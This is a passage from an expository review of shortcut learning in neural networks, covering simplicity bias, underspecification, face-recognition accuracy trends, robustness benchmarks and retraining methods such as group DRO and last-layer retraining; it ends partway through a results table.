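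In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied an image classifier that scored well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They used a method that highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to the classifier's decision. In some horse pictures, it highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Removing the tag made the classifier's evidence for "horse" much weaker, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

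The tag is a marker in the data, like those in the previous section. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also trained a deep neural network, one with many layers of processing, on the same photographs. It relied on the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag made almost no difference. The comparison isn't perfect, because the deep network had already learned from other pictures. It also had its own shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding the researchers had added at the edges to make the pictures square.

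The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists similar cases in medical imaging, language models and cybersecurity. Researchers who attribute the errors to how models learn argue that training favours features that are easy to learn, and that a model can learn an easy proxy even when the right feature is in the data.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. A shortcut works on both the training examples and new examples from the same source, so an ordinary test cannot distinguish it from the intended rule.

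In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the pictures indicated that shape was the intended feature.

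A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns at every position in a picture, could not have taken this shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues therefore hold that what a model learns depends on the data, the network's architecture, the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) and the method of optimisation. The most common loss function, for example, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple rule that works.

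### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules. It often helps, because simple rules tend to work on new examples. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested what happens when the simple rule is not the best one. They called a feature simple if one cut-off separates the two categories. In their complex features, the categories alternate in five or seven bands, so a classifier needs four or six cut-offs.

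Researchers tested which features a network used by shuffling a feature's values among the test examples. If this made no difference to the results, the network was not using the feature. In one experiment, the data contained one simple feature and 249 complex ones, and any one of the 250 was enough to classify every example correctly. Shuffling all 249 complex features had no effect, but shuffling the simple one reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

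They found the same pattern in pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. The digit was 0 whenever the photograph showed a car, and 1 whenever it showed a truck. Four well-known types of network reached 100% accuracy by using only the digit, although a network given only the photographs reached 95.4%. The digit was also the more accurate feature, so this result does not by itself prove a preference for simplicity.

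A further experiment removed that doubt by making the simple feature right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was still always right. The networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new examples. When the researchers deleted the simple feature and retrained the networks on the same number of examples, accuracy rose to 100%, so the networks could learn the better rule, but not while an easier one was available. At the port gate, a network with this bias would learn the vest rule, which is wrong 5% of the time, even if a more complicated rule about badges were always right.

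The networks also remained highly confident when the complex features contradicted the simple one, so Chow's rule would not have made them decline.

All of this evidence comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used such data because it is hard to define what counts as a feature in real pictures. They provided a rigorous definition, but only for small networks. The bias may also be less absolute than it first appeared, since *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that do use the photograph in the combined pictures.

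### A linear model with a perfect feature

Even a simple model can come to rely on a shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model, which adds up weighted features, on 1,000 examples with 300 features each. One feature always gave the right label. Another agreed with the label only 90% of the time, but its values were ten times as large. The model got every training example right, but it scored below 40%, worse than guessing, on test examples in which the larger feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

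An example's margin is how far its score lies on the correct side of the threshold, and it is negative when the answer is wrong. When a linear model can fit all its training examples, standard training moves it towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. This favours the shortcut, because a weight of 0.1 on the larger feature produces as much margin as a weight of 1 on the reliable one.

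The shortcut still gives the wrong answer for about 100 of the 1,000 training examples. The model gets these right by memorising random noise in the other 298 features. The memorised noise doesn't help on new examples, and the model was right on only about 30% of those where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

Puli and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut's values are large enough and there are enough noise features. They also prove that a linear model that gave every training example the same margin would use only the reliable feature, if there are more examples than features. The data already contained enough information for the model to rely on that feature, so in this case the problem is the objective used in standard training.

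### How a shortcut holds back the true feature

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyzed step by step how a small neural network comes to rely on a shortcut. Each input is a list of d numbers, all of them +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as "exclusive or", or XOR. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label in a share 1 − λ of cases, the majority group, and is the opposite of the label in the remaining share λ, the minority group. The other numbers are random.

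The first two numbers are useful only together. If the port accepted blue badges on even dates and red badges on odd dates, checking whether a badge was valid would require knowing both its colour and the date. The vest is informative on its own.

The network has a layer of neurons, each of which multiplies the inputs by its own weights and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the neuron multiplies it by an output weight and passes it on. All weights start small and random, so a neuron's weight on the third number may have the opposite sign to its output weight, in which case the neuron moves the answer away from the shortcut. Training makes the two signs match in every neuron during a very short first phase.

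The shortcut then grows exponentially, because each training step increases the weight on the third number roughly in proportion to the weight's current size. At 5% per step, for example, it would double about every 14 steps. The weights that detect XOR also grow in proportion to their size, but their initial boost is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, or about 100 when each input has 10,000 numbers. By the end of this phase, the network's answer for almost every input matches the third number.

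After that, the network's success on the majority group slows its learning of the true feature. With the loss function used here, an example with margin m influences the next training step in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m). This logistic weight is 0.5 at the start, when margins are close to zero. Once the shortcut has given an example a margin of 5, the weight is 0.0067, or about 75 times smaller. The majority examples also obey the XOR rule, so the network could still learn it from them, but they now have hardly any influence on training.

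The minority examples have margins of around −5, so each has a weight of 0.993, but there are few of them. If λ is 0.001, the average weight over all examples is only 0.0077.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that as d grows, accuracy on the majority group tends to 1 and accuracy on the minority group tends to 0. This happens even when the network sees enough examples that it would learn XOR without the shortcut. It also happens in almost every training run, whatever the random starting weights and the sample. So q(x), the per-input error rate from the first section, is close to 1 for almost every minority input.

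The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows, so the minority group must become vanishingly rare. This is because minority examples push down the weight on the shortcut. The majority pushes the weight up in proportion to (1 − λ)/(1 + e^m), and the minority pushes it down in proportion to λ/(1 + e^−m). The two balance at the margin m = log((1 − λ)/λ). If λ stays constant, the weight on the shortcut stops growing at that margin, and the weight on the true feature can catch up.

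LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed this case in a simplified version with a single neuron. The table applies their formulas with a learning rate of 0.05, the value in their simulations:

| Share of exceptions, λ | Margin at which the shortcut stops growing | Steps for the true feature to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 35 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 152 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | about 1,000 |

Rare exceptions therefore greatly delay learning of the true feature, but in this simplified version they do not prevent it. No one has yet proved this for a full network with constant λ. In simulations with 100 numbers per input, the true feature remained suppressed when λ was small, but several neurons learned it around step 500 when λ was large enough. Even then, some neurons detected XOR while others still carried the shortcut.

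Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found a similar sequence in experiments with coloured digits, reported in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. Networks learned the colour, which was the shortcut, early in training, and the shape of the digit became dominant only later. Training on smaller batches of examples, which makes each step more random, reduced the networks' reliance on colour.

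Li and colleagues' theory predicts that training on all the data at once favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours the true feature. In the XOR theorem, the network favours the shortcut even though it learns from random batches. The two results may not conflict, because they rest on different assumptions. The XOR proof requires very large batches, and Li and colleagues assume that the network has already formed separate parts for the shortcut and the true feature.

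### Where shortcuts sit in a network

If a shortcut were confined to one layer of a network, an engineer might be able to find and repair that layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for such a layer. They added handwritten digits to the corners of photographs so that the digit usually matched the object's category. They also used bird pictures whose backgrounds usually matched the type of bird, and pictures of faces in which hair colour was correlated with sex.

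They divided each of four types of network into six consecutive blocks of layers. They then trained pairs of networks side by side, with some blocks learning from pictures with the shortcut and others from clean pictures without it. Finally, they measured the error on clean test pictures.

No single block accounted for the whole effect of the shortcut. When only the last block learned from pictures with the shortcut, the objects and birds showed almost no additional error. For the faces, the additional error was at most 18% of what it was when the whole network learned from such pictures. The last block does not easily learn to rely on the shortcut unless the earlier blocks have made it prominent.

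Training only the last block on clean pictures removed between 67% and 88% of the additional error. The earlier blocks had therefore kept most of the information about the real object, but the last block had not been using it. This matches the XOR simulations, in which some neurons carried the shortcut and others carried the true feature. The finding also matters for attempts to repair a model by retraining.

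The location also depended on the kind of shortcut. The networks picked up the digit in the corner in earlier blocks than the more abstract link between hair colour and sex.

### Underspecification

In practice, several features may be about equally easy to learn, and chance may decide which one a network uses, although the experiments on simplicity bias suggest that all networks will use the same one. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on an ordinary test. The procedure selects only for test performance, so it returns one of these models arbitrarily.

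Suppose all staff in the pictures from the port wear both a vest and a yellow helmet, and no outsider wears either. One training run might produce a model that relies on the vest, and another a model that relies on the helmet. Both would classify further pictures of the same kind correctly. An outsider in a vest would get past only the model that relies on vests.

D'Amour and colleagues revealed such differences with stress tests, which examine a model's behaviour in ways that an ordinary test does not. A stress test may compare accuracy across groups of people, use data from a different source, or change one detail of an input and check whether the answer changes. They trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random starting values. In every area, the copies did about equally well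 on the ordinary test, but their stress-test results varied.

They distinguish this from cases in which the data make a shortcut unavoidable. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous. The marks may reflect information that the photograph does not otherwise show, so the most accurate rule for such photographs has to use them. Every well-trained copy of the model would then share the same fault, and the data would be the cause. If identically trained copies have different faults, the training data cannot be the whole explanation.

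If half of all training runs produce a model that is wrong on a particular face, q(x) is 0.5 for that face. Once an operator installs one of those models, however, it will be wrong on that face nearly every time. Underspecification therefore makes it hard to predict which errors a new model will have, but it does not make them less systematic once the model is in use.

### Data and learner as joint causes

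Every shortcut in these experiments relied on a correlation in the training data. If vests were equally common among staff and outsiders, they would not help a model tell the two groups apart, whatever the training method. Supporters of the data view can therefore argue that the correlation is the real cause, and that the model merely learns to use it.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a simple model of how the two causes combine. Each input has a true feature of strength β_c, which always agrees with the label, and a shortcut of strength β_s, which agrees with the label in a share α of cases. The shortcut dominates early learning if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. When α is 0.5, the left side is zero, so the shortcut cannot dominate. When α is 0.95, as for the vest, the shortcut dominates if it is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the true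 feature. A shortcut twice as strong as the true feature dominates if it agrees with the label in more than 75% of cases.

The apparent preference for simplicity might come from the data. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, raises the possibility that networks merely favour patterns that occur often, and that simple patterns are common in nature or in the data people collect. This would explain many ordinary cases, but it fits less well with Shah and colleagues' experiment, in which networks used a feature that was right 95% of the time and ignored others that were always right.

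The amount of data also matters. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the data as briefly as possible, using a rule and corrections for the rule's errors. A complex rule takes longer to describe but needs fewer corrections, so it shortens the total description only when there are enough examples.

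Suppose the complex rule is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is wrong on 5% of examples, correcting it takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the complex rule becomes the better choice after about 3,500 examples. If the shortcut is wrong on only one example in 1,000, the switch takes about 88,000 examples. If the data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, the complex rule never becomes the better choice. More data from the same source can therefore help only if the source includes exceptions. Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks switched features in the order this theory predicts.

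Changing only the training method can change how well a model performs. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared two optimisation methods on pictures of digits with an added pixel that served as a shortcut. Neither method was safer in general. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, did better than a newer one called Muon when the pixel was faint. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because models trained with it learned both features at the same time instead of concentrating on the stronger one.

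Differences between groups may also remain after the data are corrected. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a bias towards simplicity can harm a group even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples may be more complex for a model than another's. This might partly explain why balanced face data did not produce equal performance for men and women, although nobody has shown that it does.

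Tsoy and Konstantinov's photographs with digits in the corner allow a direct comparison of the two causes. The table shows the error on clean test pictures, depending on how often the researchers had made the digit match the object during training:

| Network | Digit unrelated to object | Match in 15 of 16 pictures | Match in 127 of 128 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.9% | 5.1% | 11.6% |
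| DeiT-Ti | 3.4% | 8.6% | 17.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.3% | 11.5% | 25.3% |
| VGG-11 | 7.2% | 26.3% | 52.4% |

Making exceptions one-eighth as common roughly doubled each network's error. With the same pictures, the worst network made 3.8 to 5.2 times as many errors as the best. Removing the link between digit and object would have prevented the additional errors in all four networks, but the choice of network largely determined how much the link increased the error. Networks that were more accurate without the link also lost less accuracy because of it.

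## The view that better models will leave few such errors

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiment, the networks that did best on clean pictures also lost the least accuracy to the shortcut. Optimists expect this to hold widely. They think shortcuts come from weak models and small data sets, and that a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures will have seen enough cows on beaches to stop relying on grass to recognize cows. They expect some errors to keep repeating, but too few to need special treatment.

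### How far face recognition has improved

Face recognition provides the best evidence for this view. In 2018 NIST reported that at least 28 developers had produced algorithms that outperformed the best one from late 2013. In the June 2026 talk, Grother illustrated the progress with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while two from 2024 and 2025 gave them a similarity score that fewer than one in two million pairs of photographs of different people would reach.

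Grother also put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with other photographs. Algorithms from about 2023 could rank the portrait first, with a high score, when his head was turned 60 degrees in the search photograph. In the 2026 version of the demonstration, algorithms could do so with a full profile.

NIST's rankings of search algorithms compare misses at a threshold where three in 1,000 searches for absent people return a match, as Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* explains. In 2023 the best algorithm found 99.88% of the people in a test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. The Federation of American Scientists gives the later figures in this table:

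| Date | Task | True matches missed by the best algorithm | False positives allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Search of 12 million mugshots | 0.12% | 3 in 1,000 searches |
| 2025 | Search of 1.6 million mugshots | 0.05% | 3 in 1,000 searches |
| January 2025 | Comparison of two good frontal photographs | 0.13% | 1 in 33,000 comparisons |
| March 2026 | Comparison of two mugshots | 0.2% | 1 in a million comparisons |

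The rows differ in gallery size and strictness, so they don't form a single trend. In the Federation's like-for-like comparisons, misses fell between 2020 and 2025 by a factor of five in mugshot searches and by a factor of three in comparisons of two photographs. Over several decades, errors have halved about every two years, a rate that would reduce them by a factor of 5.7 in five years.

IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that its latest algorithm made over 40% fewer errors in searches of visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry. An error rate that halves every two years falls by only 29% a year. But the announcement gives no absolute error rates, and vendors choose which results to publicise.

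An operator's algorithm may also be much worse than the best one. In March 2026 the company Iris ID entered an algorithm that ranked 112th out of more than 350 on pairs of border photographs, ahead of more than two thirds of the entries. It missed 1.08% of true matches when the false match rate was one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

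### Where the remaining errors are

In a talk titled "Face Recognition: A Solved Problem?", Grother said that a search succeeds 100% of the time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, and the image is of reasonable quality and has not been manipulated. Grother added caveats for twins, covered faces, attacks and demographic differences. Liguori (2026), in *Benchmarking and Evaluation*, summarised the session as showing that recognition is roughly solved "in good conditions".

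One of these conditions is that the person is in the database. The 100% therefore accounts for misses but not for searches for people who are absent, which are the ones that can lead to a false match with a stranger.

Outside these conditions, errors rise steeply. The Federation of American Scientists reports that when the best mugshot algorithm had to match kiosk camera pictures to visa photographs, its miss rate rose from one in 500 to one in 30. Grother showed results for a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm that searched 1.6 million border photographs for people whose stored picture was ten years old. It missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males who were young teenagers in the stored picture. Other algorithms did much better, but recognition was generally most accurate for people aged 30 to 60. A test with few pictures of teenagers would hide most of these misses in its average, much as unbalanced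 collections hid the errors that *Gender Shades* found.

Poor images can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother showed that images of two different people can get a high similarity score when they are as small as 32 by 24 pixels, and that both kinds of error increase as the head turns away from the camera. Raising the camera's resolution or rejecting tiny faces would prevent some of these errors without changing the algorithm.

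Identical twins are harder to deal with. About 0.7% of people in the United States have an identical twin, so a random gallery of 12 million people would include roughly 84,000 of them. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025) suggests that algorithms may never tell twins apart, and that using other information in the records is a more promising way to distinguish them.

Klare's findings only partly support the optimists' view, even though Klare works for ROC, a company that sells face recognition. Progress was rapid on difficult pictures. For faces turned by more than 45 degrees, the ten best algorithms of the previous three years made less than a third as many errors as the ten best older ones. For visa and border photographs, however, errors had fallen only by a factor of about 1.5, and for pairs of mugshots accuracy had hardly changed.

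This may mean that the mugshot test has become too easy. Klare pointed out that searches of large mugshot galleries were still improving, and proposed testing pairs at stricter thresholds. Some of the apparent errors that remain may also be mistakes in the records. If an algorithm appears to miss 2 in 1,000 true matches, and 1 in 1,000 pairs labelled as the same person actually shows two people, half of the apparent misses could be correct answers. Klare asked whether the ten best algorithms all fail on the same comparisons and, if so, whether the algorithms or the human labels are wrong.

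### Larger training sets

Evidence on everyday objects also favours the optimists. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of unusual images, such as sketches, silhouettes, rotated photographs and pictures with added noise. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories.

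The size of the training set had the largest effect on accuracy. ResNet-50, a standard network, averaged 55.9% when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures and 67.7% when also trained on 940 million others. The best model, Noisy Student, reached 82.9% using 300 million pictures. Using a vision transformer, a newer type of network, had no significant effect on accuracy by itself, though the type of network did influence how much a model gained from more data.

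The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets. People still did better on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. A model that relies on texture gets this last kind wrong, so the models of 2021 still trailed people on the test that most directly used a misleading cue. People might have done better on all the sets if they had had more time to look.

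### LAION-C

These results have another possible explanation. When a model is trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the internet, some of them are probably blurred or noisy, so a test with blur and noise is no longer unfamiliar. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) made this criticism of ImageNet-C, a widely used test that adds blur, noise, weather effects and digital faults to photographs. They easily found similar pictures in LAION-400M, a training dataset collected from the web.

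They therefore designed six distortions that would be rare even on the internet, each at five levels of intensity:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of a grid with another photograph of a similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, slanted strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with between 150 and 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
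- Stickers covers it with between 100 and 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Nineteen people and 58 models sorted the distorted pictures into 16 categories. The people had 2.5 seconds to look at each one. The best model averaged 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best human results and 47.0% for the average person. ResNet-50 managed only 19.9%. The table shows the highest accuracy for each distortion:

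| Distortion | Best model | Best person |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% |

This is strong evidence that recent models can handle inputs unlike their training pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models no longer depend on a single strategy that fails when one cue is distorted.

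Some of the models' lead may nevertheless come from shortcuts. At the highest intensity, the stickers hid about 92% of the object, yet some models still named it correctly. Li and colleagues think these models used traces of the background, which could help because the distortion left each object in its usual surroundings. LAION-C therefore tests whether a model can cope with damaged cues, but not with misleading ones, such as a vest worn by an outsider.

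Most of the remaining errors were also avoidable. When Li and colleagues retrained one model on pictures with the same six distortions, its average accuracy rose from about 57% to about 88%. The distorted pictures therefore still contained enough information to prevent more than two thirds of its errors, although the retrained model probably used features that people would not.

### Shortcuts in models that handle images and text

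Chatbots that accept images were trained on even more varied material. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on LAION-C, better than the average person but worse than the best specialised image models.

*Seeing What's Not There* (2025), by Hosseini and colleagues, tested such models for shortcuts with a method called SpurLens. It uses a language model to suggest things that often appear alongside an object, and an object detector to sort pictures by whether those things are present. The models recognised the object less often without these cues. In pictures that didn't contain the object, the cues could make the models report it more than ten times as often.

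An overall error rate can hide this effect when the cue rarely appears without the object, as with the vests at the port gate. SpurLens shows that the models it tested still relied on shortcuts despite their large and varied training sets. Those models are now well behind the best, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

### Scattered or consistent errors

There is also a dispute over whether the errors of large models are systematic at all. In a 2025 essay, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that AI mistakes differ from human ones. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, and often recognize when they know too little. According to Schneier and Sanders, a language model's mistakes are spread more evenly across topics, and it can be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. They suggested asking a model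 the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the answers.

This remedy works only if the errors change from one attempt to the next. In the studies by Hong and by Tan described earlier, models often repeated the same wrong answer. Errors that look scattered to a person can still recur on the same inputs.

Geirhos and colleagues described models' errors on sketches as "highly systematic", but the models often got different pictures wrong than people did. More accurate models did not reliably make more human-like errors. Noisy Student was the most accurate, but its error consistency with people (κ) was 0.17, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary ResNet-50. A human supervisor may therefore struggle to foresee a model's errors even when the model repeats them.

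*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, measured how much of a model's error is consistent. The researchers gave models the same task repeatedly and divided the error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. They call the share of error due to variance "incoherence".

Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and a model gets a question wrong with probability q. Its average squared error is q, of which q² is bias and q(1 − q) is variance, so the incoherent share is 1 − q. A question the model gets wrong on 90% of attempts has an incoherent share of 10%, and one it gets wrong on 20% of attempts has a share of 80%.

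Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models tended to make more consistent errors on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were often at least as incoherent as those of smaller models.

These findings apply only partly to recognition. A face recognition algorithm does not reason at length, and it always gives the same two photographs the same score, so by this measure its errors have no variance.

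A chatbot that identifies an object in a picture is an intermediate case, because its answers usually involve some randomness but may need only a few words. If the pattern in *The Hot Mess of AI* extends to such short tasks, larger models would make fewer errors, and a larger share of those errors would repeat.

### What a lower average leaves open

Falling error rates suggest that further progress is possible, but they do not show whether the remaining errors repeat. Suppose a system makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions, of which 400 are random and 100 recur on the same people. If a new version removes all the random errors, the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, but those people are no better off, and the share of errors that repeat rises from 20% to 100%. A version that removed the repeated errors and left the random ones would have a higher error rate, 4%.

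A lower error rate also does not guarantee fewer errors in total. The Federation of American Scientists notes that more accurate systems may produce more errors because operators use them more widely. If the error rate falls to a fifth of its earlier level and the number of searches grows tenfold, the number of errors doubles.

To find out which kind of error remains, researchers need results for individual people and pictures. Klare proposed that NIST examine the remaining failures in its easier tests and share its findings with developers. Such a study could separate failures caused by wrong labels or unusable pictures, which a better algorithm can't fix, from failures on faces that it might learn to recognise.

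## Whether retraining removes a shortcut

Once developers know which inputs a system keeps getting wrong, they can retrain it. If the data caused the errors, training on better data should remove them. If the learning process is at fault, developers may also have to change the training method, because a new model could pick up the same shortcut or a different one. Researchers have tried both changes, mostly on a few standard datasets where they know the shortcut in advance.

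### Worst-group accuracy and the Waterbirds test

Researchers measure reliance on a known shortcut by splitting each category of test examples into those with the shortcut and those without it. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy in the group where it does worst. The port gate has four groups, because staff and outsiders can each come with or without a vest. The vest rule is always wrong about staff without vests and outsiders with them, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%, although it is right 95% of the time overall.

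*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a widely used test in which a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The pictures combine photographs of birds with new backgrounds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

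After ordinary training, a network classified 97.3% of new pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst. It classified every training picture correctly, including exceptions such as waterbirds on land, so it had probably memorised the exceptions instead of learning to ignore the background. Errors on the exceptions hardly affect the average because they are rare. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the pictures.

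Ordinary training had similar results on two other collections. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the model must recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is the person's sex. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" serve as a shortcut for contradiction. Average accuracy was 82.5%, and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

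### Three ways to retrain

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead looks for the parameters θ that make the largest group loss as small as possible:

min over θ of max over g of E_g[loss]

Here E_g[loss] is the average loss in group g. The method needs a group label for every training example, so somebody has to know what the shortcut is and record whether each picture contains it.

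Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO often achieves little by itself. A large network can memorise all its training examples, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves nothing to improve. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. They therefore prevented memorisation, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. With the penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% in the worst group on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Without group DRO, the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 21.3%, because a network trained only to do well on average tends to get the exceptions wrong when it cannot memorise them.

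*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that needs far fewer group labels. Developers first train an ordinary model for a short time and list the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a final model, counting each listed example several times. The method assumes the first model has learned the shortcut but not yet memorised the exceptions, so its mistakes are mostly exceptions.

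At the port gate, a first model that had learned the vest rule would misclassify the 400 staff without vests and the 100 outsiders with vests. If retraining counts each of them 19 times, the 400 staff weigh as much as the 7,600 staff with vests, and the 100 outsiders weigh as much as the 1,900 outsiders without vests. The vest then carries no information about who is staff. However, mislabelled pictures also end up on the list of errors and count 19 times.

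Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments (a collection of online comments). That was 75% of the improvement group DRO achieved with full group labels. The method still needed group labels on a small validation set, which its developers used to choose settings such as the length of the first training run.

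In the third method, from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), developers retrain only the last layer, which combines the network's features into an answer. They use a set with the same number of examples from each group. The method assumes that the earlier layers already detect the right feature and that the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. Tsoy and Konstantinov's results support this assumption, since retraining the last block on clean pictures removed most of the additional error. The method would fail in the case the XOR theorem describes, where the network barely learns the true feature.

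Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the balanced set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that, in the original experiments, a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data gave results similar to group DRO's. The balanced set should preferably contain examples the network has not trained on.

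### Changing only the data

Group DRO improved Waterbirds results without any new pictures, which supports those who blame the learning process. But changing only the data can work about as well. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks in the ordinary way on 40% of the Waterbirds pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 58.2% when they chose the pictures at random and 83.3% when they chose them to make the groups as equal as possible.

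Both repairs relied on group labels. Dharmasiri and colleagues also tested selection methods that do not need them, such as keeping the examples on which a first model made the largest errors. These examples include many exceptions to the shortcut, so the shortcut is usually weaker in the selected data. On Waterbirds, this method raised worst-group accuracy to 74.6%. In CivilComments, a model has to recognise toxic comments and may use the mention of a group such as Muslims as a shortcut. There, the method lowered worst-group accuracy to 63.0%, compared with 77.4% for a random selection.

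A weaker shortcut in the data does not guarantee a more reliable model. Examples can be difficult because they are exceptions to the shortcut, but also because they are mislabelled or very unusual. In very small selections with groups of equal size, choosing the most difficult examples from each group worked no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse.

### The 2026 reproducibility study

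Delzer and Bender tested what happens when exceptions are much scarcer than in most earlier experiments. They used five image collections, four of them in two versions, which made nine tests in all:

- Squares contains artificial pictures in which the brightness of a small square determines the category, and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- CelebA Smiling has a watermark whose opacity usually matches whether the person is smiling.
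- CelebA Blond uses sex as a shortcut for hair colour.
- Camelyon17 contains tissue samples from two hospitals, and the hospital's characteristic colouring is a shortcut for cancer.
- Follicles contains microscope images in which the size of an ovarian follicle is a shortcut for its stage of growth.

Each version except Follicles had only 800 training and 200 validation pictures. The smallest groups had eight training and two validation pictures.

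The study compared last-layer retraining and group DRO with three methods that use explanations of a model's decisions. P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the shortcut, and removes that direction. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for depending on it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each picture until the model changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the object itself has changed. If only the shortcut has changed, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label.

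The table gives averages over the nine tests, calculated from Delzer and Bender's results with correct group labels. CFKD did not use group labels.

| Method | Average of the group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy | Lowest and highest worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | 1.0% to 48.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% | 1.5% to 70.8% |
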